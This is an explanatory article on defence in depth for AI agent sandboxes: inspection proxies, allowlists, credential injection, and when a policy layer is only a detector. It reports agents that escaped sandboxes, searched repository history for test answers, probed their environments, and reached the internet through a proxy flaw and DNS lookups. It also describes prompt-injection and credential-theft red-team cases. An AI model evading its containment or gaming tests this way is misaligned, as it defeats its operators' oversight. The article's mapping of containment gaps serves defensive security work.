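# Defence in depth for AI agent sandboxes: when a policy layer should be a detector rather than the sole barrier

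## How an agent sandbox and its inspection proxy work

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or an API. The model proposes an action, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the task ends. An agent with a shell can delete a directory or send a file to an untrusted server, so developers commonly run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network destinations the agent's code can reach.

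A sandbox with no network would be easy to defend, but most jobs need some egress, meaning network traffic that leaves the sandbox. Many operators therefore send that traffic through an inspection proxy, a program that reads requests and allows, blocks, changes or logs them. Deciding how much of the system's safety can rest on the proxy requires some knowledge of the parts around it.

### Why the agent counts as untrusted

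*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as a completely untrusted component. An operating system has to stay secure even when someone tricks one of its users into running malicious code, and the paper puts the model in that user's position. The paper is about general-purpose assistants, but its reasoning also applies to coding tools.

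*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts the risks by source. The first is user misuse, where a person directs the agent to do something harmful, either out of malice or because they don't understand the command they asked for. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. It observes that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The third is outside attackers, who work through files, tools and network access, or directly attack the supporting software, including the proxy.

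Attackers typically use prompt injection, placing text where the model will read it and follow it as an instruction. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the attacker's text is in the task description, from indirect prompt injection, where it is in a tool's output, for example when the agent opens a file or a web page. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls indirect injection the primary threat to coding agents and lists malicious repositories, pull requests and git histories among its sources.

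The direct kind can be just as effective. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to launch Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's built-in defences had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have prevented the theft, through egress controls and limits on which files the agent could read.

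Checking each command before it runs does not solve the problem either. Coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, as NVIDIA points out, and a control that inspects the command cannot track what happens after the command starts another program. Joos and Pradel give the example of a tool that checks a patch as advertised but also silently deletes a system file. The agent's transcript shows only a successful check. Of the 340 attacks they built, 99.41% succeeded against an agent with no supervision. This result shows how little resistance an agent offers by itself, but it does not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

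### A coding agent with three destinations

One example will serve throughout. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. The agent runs in a virtual machine on the company's server, with a copy of the repository inside. It needs three outside services:

- a package registry, such as npm or PyPI, from which it installs the libraries the code depends on
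- a code host, such as GitHub, which receives the pull request
- a model API, the remote service that runs the language model and so supplies every next step

The registry is public. The code host and the model API each require a secret credential that belongs to the company.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a paper on an open-source sandbox, describes almost the same job and observes that each thing the agent needs is also a way to do harm. Data can leak over the network that brings in packages, an agent that can read a credential can send it anywhere, and the finished work is an unreviewed change to files.

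### Isolation primitives and the policy layer

Two kinds of control surround the agent. An isolation primitive is an established mechanism that limits reach without judging content.

A virtual machine runs its own operating-system kernel on virtual hardware, and code inside it can reach the host only through devices the host supplies. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a design that gives each agent its own microVM, a lightweight virtual machine. Ordinary containers instead share the host's kernel, so, as Ghosh points out, a kernel bug in one container affects all of them.

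gVisor occupies a middle position. It is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and intercepts system calls, the requests by which software asks the kernel to open a file, start a process or send data. The sandboxed code talks to gVisor in place of the host's kernel, at some cost in speed.

Namespaces are a Linux feature that gives a group of processes a restricted view of the machine, with its own process list, file mounts, user accounts and network. A process in a network namespace with no route to the outside cannot send anything there.

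A system-call filter, such as Linux's seccomp, blocks specified system calls from a process. Firecracker, the program that runs Ghosh's microVMs, applies one to itself, so an attacker who broke out of the virtual machine could still make only the system calls the filter allows.

None of these mechanisms can distinguish a bug report from a stolen key. That takes a policy layer, meaning any component that checks individual actions against rules or evaluates them with a model. The inspection proxy is the main example here, and Claude Code's permission rules are another. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that these rules assess the text of a command before it runs, whereas the operating-system sandbox constrains the running process even if the command does more than its name suggests. Joos and Pradel's system uses a language model in the policy layer to evaluate system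 calls, and passes network requests to it through a proxy. It greatly reduced the success rate of their attacks, to 10.59%, but about 36 of the 340 still succeeded.

Some designs handle isolation and network policy in separate components. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes that each have a dedicated component to enforce network policy. This component works the same way whether gVisor or a microVM isolates the sandbox.

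### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent has fixed the test, and a program inside the virtual machine prepares an HTTPS request asking the code host's API to open the pull request. The access token in the request is a placeholder that would be useless to a thief. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, an engineer's account of a production system, simedw explains that the placeholders exist so that client software does not crash when it has no key.

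The sandbox has to force every request through the proxy. Most software uses the proxy set in its environment variables, but any program can ignore them and open its own connection. simedw therefore enforces the route in the network. Each run gets a firewall that allows traffic only to the proxy's address and port. The firewall also blocks DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, because an agent can smuggle data out in the names it looks up. Ghosh instead gives the virtual machine no network card, only a private channel to the host with the proxy at the other end.

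The program then requests a tunnel to the code host from the proxy. In simedw's system, the request includes a short-lived token that identifies the run and its rights. The proxy checks that the run may contact that host and looks up the host's address itself. It rejects internal addresses, such as the one where cloud machines can get their own credentials, and connects only to the address it has checked. If the sandbox did its own lookups, an approved name could point to a forbidden machine.

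At this point the proxy meets encryption. TLS, the protocol that secures HTTPS, exists to stop anyone between client and server from reading the traffic, and a conventional proxy just forwards the encrypted bytes. Reading them takes TLS interception. A client accepts a server's identity because a certificate authority, an organisation the client already trusts, has signed the server's certificate. The operator of the sandbox creates a private certificate authority and adds it to the list that software in the sandbox trusts. The documentation of mitmproxy, the open-source proxy that simedw uses, sets out what happens next:

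1. The proxy reports that the tunnel is open, and the client starts a TLS handshake, naming the server it wants.
2. The proxy pauses that handshake, opens its own TLS connection to the real server and reads the server's certificate.
3. It generates a substitute certificate with the same names, signs it with the private authority and completes the client's handshake.
4. The client sends its request, which the proxy decrypts, and the proxy passes it on over the second connection.

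The proxy now sits between two encrypted connections and sees the request in plain text. Anyone holding the key that signs the substitute certificates could impersonate any website to that sandbox, so the key must stay secret. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, whose private key never enters the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the proxy built into Claude Code instead checks the requested hostname without decrypting the traffic.

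Because the proxy has the request in plain text, it can apply detailed rules. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that checks each request against an ordered list of rules on host, path and HTTP method (which distinguishes reading from submitting, for example) and refuses any request that no rule allows. In the running example, a rule could allow new pull requests only in this repository. A firewall could not enforce that rule because it can detect only a connection to the code host. When the Avalon-M1 proxy refuses a request, it returns an error with the reason, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. It also has an audit mode that logs requests the rules would have refused, without blocking them.

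If the request passes, the proxy swaps the placeholder for the company's real token and sends the request to the code host. The response comes back through the proxy. The swap, called credential injection, lets code in the virtual machine use the token without holding it. Docker's *Architecture* describes the same exchange for model-provider keys. Ghosh also has the proxy insert a secret only in one header and only for the hosts tied to that secret, block it anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, and strip it from responses.

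By the end of the trip, information and secrets lie in quite different places.

| Component | What it can read | Secrets it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's processes, inside the virtual machine | The task, the repository, every request before encryption | Placeholders and the short-lived run token |
| Network boundary | Addresses, ports and volume of traffic | None |
| Inspection proxy | Host, method, path, headers and body of each intercepted request | The signing key for substitute certificates; access to the real code-host token and model API key |
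| Code host, registry and model API | Requests addressed to them | Their own TLS keys; they also receive any credential the proxy attaches |

Credential injection prevents token theft but not misuse. An agent under an attacker's influence can still send any request the rules permit, and the proxy will attach the real token to it. Keeping the rules narrow therefore matters as much as hiding the token.

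### Allowlists

Those rules are usually an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions, with everything else refused. A list of forbidden destinations would have to include every server an attacker might rent. The running example needs three entries, at least in theory, but general-purpose lists are much longer. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in locked-down environments, uses a fixed list of 205 domains adapted from the default for the web version of Claude Code. Entries can also be broader than they look. Docker warns that its default list includes wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which cover many services besides the AI ones an agent is likely to need.

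An allowlist can change while the sandbox runs. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) suggests opening the network while the agent fetches its dependencies and closing it afterwards. In the running example, that would remove the registry from the list before the agent starts work on the test.

An allowlist can't make an approved destination harmless. Anthropic came to regard each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain also approves everything the agent can do there. For example, a code host that accepts pull requests may also accept uploads to a stranger's account, and a rule that names only the host permits both.

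### Failing open and failing closed

Controls also break, for example when a proxy crashes, a configuration file fails to load, or a required package is missing. A control fails open if actions still proceed when it breaks, and fails closed if they stop.

Products differ in what they do by default when a safeguard fails. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed if its sandbox cannot start. Organisations that require the sandbox can use a setting that makes this a hard failure. The command-line version of the coding agent Devin refuses to start without a working sandbox if a user or an administrator has asked for sandboxing. Ghosh's system stops the whole virtual machine if it cannot keep a required record. Failing open lets developers keep working, possibly without protection they believe they have, whereas failing closed means a missing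 package can halt the job.

In the running example, the virtual machine's only network route leads to the proxy, so if the proxy crashes, no requests get out. But failing closed protects only against faults that stop the proxy or that it can detect. A proxy that misreads a request or applies outdated rules keeps running and forwarding traffic.

Such faults are a realistic worry. Anthropic reports that in its own products the standard isolation primitives held, while the components it had built around them, including a custom allowlist proxy, exposed flaws. Docker's *Network policies* advises users to treat those policies as one layer of security, not the only one, and names the virtual machine as the primary isolation. The virtual machine prevents some harms whether or not the proxy works, such as the agent reading other files on the company's server. But if the agent tries to send the repository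 to an unapproved server and the proxy wrongly allows the request, the source code leaves the company, even though the virtual machine is intact and the firewall correctly sent the traffic to the proxy. For each harm, an operator can treat the proxy as a detector, which can miss things without breaking a safety claim, only if something else would prevent that harm when the proxy makes a mistake. Otherwise, the proxy is a barrier on which the claim depends.

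## The difference between a barrier and a detector

Whether a control is a barrier or a detector depends on what its operator claims about the system, so a single proxy can be both. A safety claim is a statement that some outcome cannot happen, such as "code in the sandbox cannot read other files on the company's server". A barrier is a control that a safety claim relies on, so the forbidden outcome can happen if the control fails. It is a sole barrier if no other control behind it would prevent that outcome. A detector reports suspected violations and may also block them, but no safety claim relies on it catching every one.

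The same control can be a barrier or a detector, even if it blocks bad requests, depending on which security claim relies on it. Suppose the company in the running example adds a filter to its proxy that looks for malicious packages arriving from the registry and stops 99 out of every 100. The remaining one runs inside the virtual machine alongside the agent. If the company claims only that a malicious package cannot touch the rest of the server, the virtual machine supports that claim by itself and the filter is a detector. If the company claims that a malicious package cannot alter the code in the pull request, it is relying on the filter as a barrier, even though the filter is known to miss one malicious package in every 100.

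The company could also make a more modest claim, for example that the filter stops most malicious packages. A detector is enough for that claim, because a measured catch rate can support it.

Network security has an older distinction that sounds similar. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an intrusion detection system as software that automates the search for signs of security incidents. An intrusion prevention system does the same and can also try to stop the incidents. Administrators can usually switch off the prevention features, leaving a detection system. The guide is still current. In 2022 NIST announced that it had retired a 2012 draft revision because the comments on it no longer fitted the relevant technologies or threats.

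Under NIST's definitions, a proxy that blocks requests is a prevention system, regardless of what people rely on it for. The definitions are a sensible way to describe a product's features, but they don't settle whether a safety claim can rest on the product. Prevention systems use a combination of detection techniques to find violations, and TechTarget's *The basics of network intrusion prevention systems* notes that none of these techniques is foolproof. A prevention system can therefore block only the violations it recognises.

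### Anderson's test for a barrier

A control is called a barrier when a claim relies on it, whether or not it deserves that reliance. The classic test of whether it does comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). James Anderson wrote it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He was worried about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run any program on the machine. An untrusted agent with a shell is in much the same position.

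The proposed defence was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson drew the list as a matrix, with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permitted actions such as reading or writing in the cells. An inspection proxy does a similar job for network traffic. In its matrix, the rows are agent runs, the columns are destinations, and the cells hold the permitted requests.

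Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- **It must always be invoked.** This is complete mediation. If the operator suspends the checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- **It must be tamper-proof.** Anyone who can alter the mechanism can cancel its checks.
- **It must be small enough to verify.** People have to be able to analyse and test it completely, or they cannot know that it works in all cases. Anderson puts this more strictly in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, where it amounts to saying that someone must be able to prove the mechanism correct.

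In the running example, the firewall provides complete mediation by leaving only one route out. If the company let its package installer connect directly to save time, the installer would become part of the barrier. The proxy must be tamper-proof, so it runs outside the virtual machine, where the agent can't edit its rules or read its signing key. Keeping the proxy small is the difficult requirement, because decrypting and interpreting web traffic takes a lot of code.

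This test is hard to pass. Anderson applied it to a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The operating system did some work on the program's behalf, such as input and output, mostly with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would answer that objection, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Anderson thought the record of successful attacks was enough to show that the system was not tamper-proof. He added that a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system of the time.

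Testing cannot substitute for this kind of analysis. The Air Force had "tiger teams" that tried to break into its systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson argued that even a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown, since a better team might have succeeded. This limit of testing matters much less for a detector. If a filter used as a detector catches 90% of a realistic set of attacks, that result is useful to the operator. If the filter is a barrier, it has failed the test, and even a score of 100% would not show that it stops attacks that weren't tested.

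Anderson also saw promise in giving each user a separate virtual machine, under a control program small enough to verify. Anderson thought the main drawback was that this might restrict the sharing of data and programs too much. Agent sandboxes have the same problem, and the proxy exists to allow some sharing.

### Deterministic and probabilistic rules

A probabilistic control, such as a language model that classifies requests, cannot be a true barrier because it is sometimes wrong. A deterministic rule, such as "refuse every host that is not on this list", gives the same answer to the same request every time, and an engineer can work out that answer from the rule.

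Repeatability alone doesn't make a control predictable. An operator may be able to configure a model to always return the same verdict on the same text, but nobody can tell by inspecting the model what verdict it will return on a request it has never received.

Anthropic states that any probabilistic defence misses some cases. It reports that Claude Code's auto mode, which approves safer actions without asking the user, catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviour before it happens. On a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% for a single attempt, but rose to 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

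A control that misses some attacks is more likely to fail the more often it is attacked. If each attempt gets through with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a filter that misses one attempt in 100, that chance is about 63% after 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance may be higher because attackers learn from their failures, or lower because many variants of one attack may fail for the same reason. A low miss rate is therefore not enough to support a safety claim that attacks cannot get through.

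Repeating an attempt doesn't make it more likely to get past a deterministic rule. The rule blocks every attempt it covers, but one it misses will succeed every time until someone fixes the rule.

A rule can also be wrong even when it works as written. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine whose allowlist permitted traffic to Anthropic's API, which the product needs. The allowlist checked the destination but not whose account would receive the data, so files from a user's workspace could end up in a stranger's Anthropic account. An outside party reported the problem, and Anthropic added a proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine.

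Cowork's allowlist supported the claim that traffic goes only to approved hosts, but users needed to know that their files would not reach strangers. Anderson's plan called for proving that the model, a formal statement of what the system should permit, was secure, and then showing that the implementation matched it. This would have separated faults in the model from faults in the implementation. The allowlist's fault was in the model, and careful coding prevents only implementation faults, such as a bug in the proxy's code.

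Anthropic's repair placed the new proxy inside the virtual machine because, from the server's side, a Cowork request looks like one from any other API client. But a control inside the machine is harder to protect from the agent than one outside it. Anthropic says it deliberately kept the controls enforced inside the machine to a minimum, and that the two enforced outside would keep working even if the agent gained full control of the machine.

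### Three deterministic controls

A destination allowlist can be a barrier that limits traffic to listed hosts. Comparing a name with a list is simple, so that check comes close to meeting Anderson's third requirement, even if the surrounding proxy does not. In the running example, the allowlist is the sole barrier against the agent sending the repository to an unlisted server. It cannot guarantee that the repository never leaks, because the agent could still leak it through the code host, which is on the list.

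A proxy that injects credentials supports the stronger claim that code in the virtual machine cannot steal the real code-host token. Anthropic makes the general point that this kind of protection holds whether the threat comes from a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. The proxy is still a barrier, because the token is safe only if the proxy never discloses it and attaches it only to requests for the code host. The proxy can do this without judging the agent's intentions correctly. The proxy's request rules are the barrier against misuse of the token.

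A secret scanner searches outgoing requests for text that looks like a key or password and blocks any request that contains it. Its patterns are usually deterministic, and an engineer can test each one. But the scanner recognises secrets only in the forms its developers anticipated, and no list of patterns covers every way of writing a piece of information. The scanner is therefore a detector, though still a useful one. Ghosh's proxy, for example, checks for known secrets only as a backup to keeping them out of the sandbox. A scanner would become the sole barrier if an operator put live keys in the sandbox and relied on the patterns to keep them there.

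### CrabTrap, a model that judges requests

The hardest case is a proxy that uses a language model to decide what may leave. *CrabTrap* (Franceschi, 2026) describes one that Brex, a financial technology company, built for its own agents and released as open-source software in April 2026. Brex wanted to run agents based on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with real credentials, but found that existing guardrails were either too restrictive for agents to do their jobs or so specialised that every new capability needed more manual work.

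CrabTrap intercepts HTTP and HTTPS requests and first checks them against static rules, which match the URL against a pattern and can also specify the HTTP method. Deny rules override allow rules, and the check takes microseconds. If no static rule matches, the request goes to a language model judge, along with a policy written in plain English for that agent. The judge returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

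The judge does not always receive the whole request. CrabTrap limits the headers to 4KB in total, prioritizing those that matter for security, so that nobody can use junk to push the policy out of the model's context. It cuts the body off at 16KB and warns the model that it has done so, which means the judge sees only the opening of a longer body. It also replaces multi-part uploads with a summary of each part. In the running example, the title and description of a pull request would fit easily, but an upload of the changed code might not.

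The judge receives everything as fields in a structured data format, which escapes special characters. Escaping stops text from spilling out of its field when an ordinary program reads the data, but a language model still reads the words inside the field and may act on them. Franceschi's claim that this format prevents prompt injection through the request is therefore too strong.

Brex argues for using CrabTrap as enforcement partly because a network-level proxy works with any agent framework or programming language. Static rules cannot anticipate every legitimate request, so a model judges the requests they don't cover. Speed turned out not to be a problem, because agents settle into regular patterns that operators can turn into static rules. In one production use, fewer than 3% of requests reached the model.

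Brex also built a tool that drafts a policy from an agent's past traffic. After a few days of real traffic, the resulting policies agreed with human judgement on "the vast majority" of requests held back for testing. Another tool replays old requests against a new policy to show which decisions would change.

These results are stronger evidence that CrabTrap is practical than that it is safe. The 3% figure comes from a single use and measures how often a request triggers a model call. Those requests are the unfamiliar ones, and may well include harmful ones. Franceschi puts no number on "the vast majority", and agreement on ordinary traffic does not measure resistance to an attacker. A policy drawn from past behaviour can also approve requests that the agent never needed to make. Brex found that its agents generated a great deal of noise, and used the logs to remove tools and whole categories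 of requests.

In the public discussion of the release, critics argued that a security control should not be built on a model and that CrabTrap belongs in auditing. They said that by the time the judge receives an outgoing request, the agent has already read any secret it contains. In their view, operating system controls should stop the agent from reading secrets, and the proxy should record what the agent tried to send and where. Others objected that the judge is open to the same kinds of manipulation as the agent, and that nobody can reason firmly about a system that makes probabilistic decisions.

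The best argument for using a policy layer as a detector is that some jobs need private information and web access at the same time, and no deterministic rule makes that combination safe. A fixed rule cannot take account of what a request is for. If a company is going to run an agent with both kinds of access anyway, a control that catches most bad requests is better than none, particularly with static rules in front of it.

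The critics' point about timing is much weaker than their point about predictability. A secret that the agent has read but cannot send is not yet lost, and the outgoing request is a good place to stop it. The reply does not really answer the point about predictability. Its argument that the judge improves the odds only supports using the judge as a detector that blocks.

When no static rule applies to a request, CrabTrap sends it if the model acting as judge returns "allow". If Brex claimed that its agents cannot make requests outside their policies, the judge would be the sole barrier for requests that no static rule covers. An operator could instead use static rules to list everything an agent may do, and use the judge only to block requests. A mistaken "allow" would then release nothing that the static rules had not already permitted, and a mistaken "deny" would block some of the agent's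 legitimate work. The judge would be a detector for every claim that the static rules support. However, someone would again have to list every legitimate request in advance, and CrabTrap would lose the flexibility that Brex built it to provide.

According to Brex's product page, the *CrabTrap* proxy audits requests and also allows or blocks them in real time. Franceschi calls the software "experimental" and says no single approach is likely to be the last word.

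### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project that appeared in March 2026, offers another way to compare controls. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including compute isolation, the network boundary and credential management, and scores each layer's strength from 0 to 4. Its scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the levels roughly as follows.

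| Score | Meaning | Example at the network boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing enforces a limit | Open network access |
| 1, cooperative | The sandboxed program can ignore or undo the control | Proxy settings in environment variables |
| 2, software-enforced | A separate program enforces the limit; the operator can reconfigure it, but the sandboxed program cannot get round it | A decrypting proxy that receives all traffic through a forced redirect |
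| 3, kernel-enforced | The operating system's kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | A network filter in the kernel |
| 4, structural | The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

One proxy can deserve different levels of trust for different jobs. On the scale, an external proxy scores 4 for holding credentials, because the secrets never enter the sandbox, but only 2 or 3 for filtering traffic. The guide has no entry for a model that judges requests, but it says that controls on the meaning of an action can generally be bypassed and are most valuable on top of strong isolation, which fits the role of a detector.

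The individual product scores should be read with caution. The project had scored 26 products when it announced version 1.0, and it marks the whole version as pending community review. According to the guide, any score based only on documentation and source code is preliminary, and scores of 3 or more ideally need hands-on testing. By that standard, the 4 for compute isolation at E2B, a cloud sandbox provider, and the 3 for Claude Code's network boundary are design claims until someone tests them. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, says nearly all the entries came from documentation.

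The scale covers two of Anderson's three requirements. A score of 1 means that the control is not always invoked, and the higher levels describe how hard it is to tamper with. The score does not reflect whether the code is small enough to verify. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why verification matters. OpenAI's agents were in a test environment whose only approved exit was a proxy, and a previously unknown flaw in that proxy let them reach Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. TechRadar gives the network boundary a 2, a score for controls that the sandboxed program cannot get round, but that was true only as long as the proxy's code had no serious flaw.

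The strength score also doesn't measure whether a rule matches the claim. According to TechRadar, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed when the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Cowork's original design would probably have met this threshold because it had a virtual machine, an egress proxy and credentials stored on the host, yet files could still reach a stranger's account. The taxonomy also has a granularity score, which would distinguish Cowork's list of hosts from a rule that inspects each request, but the threshold TechRadar describes uses only strength.

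CrabTrap's network score depends on how the operator installs it. In the basic setup, environment variables direct the agent's traffic to the proxy. This setup scores 1 however good the judge is. Even the proxy's static rules cannot be a barrier unless firewall rules block direct connections, which Franceschi presents as an optional extra layer. Adding those firewall rules would probably raise the score to 2.

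## What the proxy must intercept and what it cannot see

A proxy can enforce rules only on traffic that reaches it. Anderson's first requirement is known as complete mediation, a name from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They added that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and they distrusted designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

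In the running example, the company needs to be sure that programs in the virtual machine can send data out only through the proxy, even while the machine is starting. The proxy also has to identify which run sent each request. If the company withdraws a permission halfway through a job, the change must also apply to connections that are already open. simedw's proxy verifies a run's token when a program opens an encrypted tunnel, so an operator who cancels the token would presumably also need to close the run's existing tunnels.

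*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) draws the same lesson from Ethane, an earlier design for centrally managed networks. Ethane's central argument was that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it.

### Making the proxy the only way out

Environment variables do not force a program's traffic through the proxy, because the program can ignore them. Even a benign old tool will ignore them if it has no proxy support.

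simedw next tried one of Docker's internal networks, which has no default route to the outside. The agent's container sat on that network, and the proxy sat on both that network and an external one. This closed the main exit but left several smaller ones. Docker still supplied a name-lookup service, and the container could reach any port the proxy exposed, anything else on the same network and possibly services on the host. Firewall rules for IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system, also had no effect on traffic using the newer IPv6.

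The production system therefore relies on its single-destination firewall, adds a rule to block traffic to the host itself, and disables IPv6. The environment variables still help software find the proxy, but security does not depend on them.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes an agent firewall in which the kernel redirects traffic to the proxy, so the agent's software needs no changes. If the proxy crashes, firewall rules on the host block the traffic.

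Small routes around the proxy matter more with agents than with ordinary software because agents may search for them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken. A proxy that refuses a request may look much like a broken tool to an agent.

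### Protecting the proxy from the agent

Anderson's second requirement was that nobody can tamper with the mechanism. Running the proxy and firewall outside the sandbox mostly meets this requirement if the sandbox is also restricted. simedw assumes that the sandbox has no special privileges, cannot use the host's network directly and cannot change the host's firewall. Without those limits, the agent could send traffic around the proxy. The only way GitHub identifies for its firewall to fail open is for someone with administrator rights on the host to remove the rules.

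The proxy's settings need the same protection as its code. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes "flows", agents that run as automated jobs on GitLab's code-hosting platform, inside an open-source sandbox from Anthropic that limits network and file access. In an older copy of the page, sandboxed code could write to the directory that held the sandbox's settings file. The current version keeps the file in a separate directory and forbids writing there. Editing the file might never have affected a sandbox that was already running, depending on when the software reads its settings, but with the file moved, protection no longer depends on that timing.

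### Activity that never reaches a web proxy

In the running example, the agent can read every file in the repository, start programs and delete tests without sending a web request, so the proxy will have no record of any of it. The exposure is greater on a developer's own computer. University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* points out that the machine running an agent in an operations team usually holds cloud credentials, login keys and access to production systems. Keeping these from the agent requires file system restrictions or a virtual machine that never contains them.

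An operator who wants a record of file reads and process launches needs a source other than the proxy, and strong isolation can block that source. Companies evaluating Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection software, which tracks programs on employees' computers, could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the software out. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

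Name lookups are easy to overlook because they happen before a web request and usually travel by a different route. On 20 September 2026, a gap in OpenAI's filtering of name lookups let an agent in training communicate with an outside service, even though the web proxy had refused the agent's direct request. OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), describes a safety case which assumed that the model had no route to the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that got through. The lookup filter was a sole barrier for the first assumption.

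OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and staff stopped the run. The company then paused tool-using work on its most capable models. It added blocking at two independent layers and says either would have prevented the access. It also restricted DNS lookups to a limited list of domains and record types. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that a later review found other cases of outside access through DNS lookups that had not received the expected alert severity.

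The safest option is to allow no DNS lookups in the sandbox, as in simedw's system, where a local file gives the sandbox only the proxy's address. GitHub's firewall instead limits lookups to trusted servers. This stops the agent from querying an attacker's server directly, but a trusted server may still have to contact the attacker's server to find an answer.

simedw's proxy handles only web traffic, so the firewall has to drop all other protocols, including the diagnostic messages that computers use to test connections. Such limits can break legitimate work. In June 2026 a change to GitLab's default configuration made its flows depend on WebSocket, a protocol that begins as a web request and then keeps a two-way connection open. GitLab's sandbox proxy did not support WebSocket, so flows in new or uncustomised projects could not start, according to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail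 to start* (2026).

Encryption can also hide a request from the proxy. Some programs accept only a particular certificate from their server and may reject the proxy's substitute even when the rest of the sandbox trusts it. The operator then has to do without the program or let its traffic through unread. Badly configured certificates create another risk. simedw warns that agents are very good at finding the tempting fix of switching off certificate checking. This may not get them past the proxy, but the setting can end up in the code they write. In the running example, the company could find it in the pull request.

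Some of an agent's tools run outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers from the virtual machine to the user's computer. These programs give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and some needed to work with local software such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install, and administrators decide which to allow. A rule that covers all traffic from the virtual machine therefore does not cover everything the agent can do.

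### Requests that look legitimate

Even when the proxy can read every word of a request, it may not be able to determine whether the agent should have sent it. Tran and colleagues point out that rules about destinations can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved service but not from oversharing with an approved one. Their example is medical information, which is appropriate in a health application but not in a restaurant-booking service. In the running example, the agent might copy a real customer's details from a test file into the pull request description, and the request would still have the correct host, method, path and token.

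The proposed solution is to check each transfer against rules about the sender, the recipient, the task and labels on the data. Such a check could be deterministic, which would make it much easier to rely on than a model's judgement of the request. But if a model attaches the labels, a wrong label will lead to a wrong decision however reliable the check is. The approach looks most promising for data that already has a clear label, such as everything in a medical database.

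Logs have the same limitation. Anthropic observes that when a malicious tool result has caused an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore tries to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although it admits that this adds delay and is not a perfect defence.

### What an allowed service can reach

People who write an allowlist usually ask what data could leave through each entry. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that they should also ask what each service can connect to. An agent that takes over an allowed service gains whatever access that service has. In the July 2026 OpenAI incident, the sandbox could not reach the internet, but an internal package server on its allowlist could.

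Suppose the company in the running example runs its own package server, which fetches libraries from the public registry. GitLab would advise letting the virtual machine download packages but blocking the server's administrative functions, which an installer never needs. The server should be able to contact only the registries it serves. With both limits, a flaw in the server would expose much less. GitLab also recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were directly on the internet. Many companies protect internal services less carefully than public ones, so this could mean a lot of extra work.

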